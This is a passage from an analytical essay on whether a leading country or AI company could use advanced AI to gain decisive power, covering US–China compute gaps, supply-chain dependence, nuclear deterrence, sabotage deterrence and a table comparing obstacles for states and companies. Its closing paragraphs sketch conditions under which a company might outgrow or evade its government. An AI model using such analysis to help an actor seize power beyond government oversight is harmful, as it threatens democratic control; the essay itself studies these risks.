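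Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these multiples suggest. If the best developer in each country had the same share of its country's compute, the earlier estimate of the lead that compute provides would put the American developer about 11 months ahead with a sixfold advantage and about 17 months ahead with a 17-fold advantage. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to TIME, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in early December. Copying probably explains much of the difference between the predicted and actual lags. With less access to chips and stronger defences against distillation, the lag could grow to nine months (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

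So the United States is pulling away in chips, but not yet in models. A 17-month lead would be the longest since GPT-4, but it would give the United States power over the rest of the world only if AI could transform weapons or industry in that time.

### What stands in the leader's way?

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, suggests asking what materials any route to world power needs, how long it takes and how others could counter it. The economic route needs an enormous amount of physical capital, such as factories and machines. The world has about $400 trillion of it, and Davidson expects AGI to let it double about once a year at first. At that rate, a leader that started with $1 trillion would need more than eight years to match the rest of the world. Davidson later thought faster doubling was more plausible if research had already gone through an intelligence explosion.

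Data centres also take time to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in compute fragile because of limits on the power grid, slow permits and political opposition. China has plenty of energy but too few chips.

No country can make advanced chips alone. The United States depends on TSMC and ASML, and would need many years to replace either. It also depends on China, which supplies more than 5% of American chip makers' equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths they need (Ruberry 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*). But China is in the weaker position. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

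Suppliers could use this dependence to bargain, and MacAskill suggests that they might demand a copy of the leader's model. The leader could avoid such threats by sharing control. One proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is based on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and its partners would have a real say in a few decisions. The world might still end up with one dominant actor, but no single government would fully control it.

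Nuclear weapons protect even poor countries. North Korea has a tiny fraction of world output, yet its bombs make invading it extremely dangerous. Outgrowing a nuclear power doesn't give the leader control over it, and a leader that wanted control would have to disarm it first. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines and the leader has a 95% chance of sinking each one before it can fire. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the chance for each is 99%, the chance of sinking all ten is still only about 90%, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. MacAskill's scenario requires an AI that can do far better than this and a leader that trusts it without a test.

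Rivals might not wait until the leader had such an AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country control. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and could go as far as bombing data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and expects the threat to deter states from seeking such control.

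A rival three months behind can catch up by sabotaging the leader's project enough to delay it for three months, without destroying it. But critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger is obvious. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states may miss a real breakthrough, or attack because they wrongly believe a rival has made one.

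Suppose, using invented numbers, that five in every hundred large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies correctly flag 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. Out of a hundred projects, they would flag about 14 and be wrong about nine or ten of them. A state that bombed every flagged project would mostly be starting wars over ordinary commercial models. Threats of sabotage may still make a leader more cautious, but they are a less reliable safeguard than submarines.

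### Which obstacles also bind a company?

| Obstacle | For a leading state | For a company facing its own government |
|---|---|---|
| Slow physical build-up | Years, even with very fast growth | Worse, because it starts with far less |
| Dependence on suppliers | Foreign ones, some of them allies | Foreign and domestic ones, which its government can pressure |
| Nuclear deterrence | Protects its rivals | Protects its government, and the company has none |
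| Theft and copying | Hard to stop across a whole economy | Easier to limit inside one organisation |
| Alliances of the weaker | Other states can trade without it | Its rivals can support the government |
| Sabotage | Risky, and may start a war | Hardly needed, since police can enter the building |

Copying is the one obstacle that is clearly smaller for a company than for a country. Davidson notes that a company can refuse every sale that would help others catch up, which a country full of competing firms can't easily do. He thinks a company could conceivably outgrow the world, but only if it first gained a monopoly on frontier AI and then built physical capital extremely fast, before another company caught up. In his example, $1 trillion of robots and factories would have to double every month for nine months to exceed the rest of the world's capital.

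The company's government would have those nine months to notice. In June 2026, just three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw it. A company would have a better chance if officials already relied on its AI to run the army and the civil service, or if some officials were helping it.
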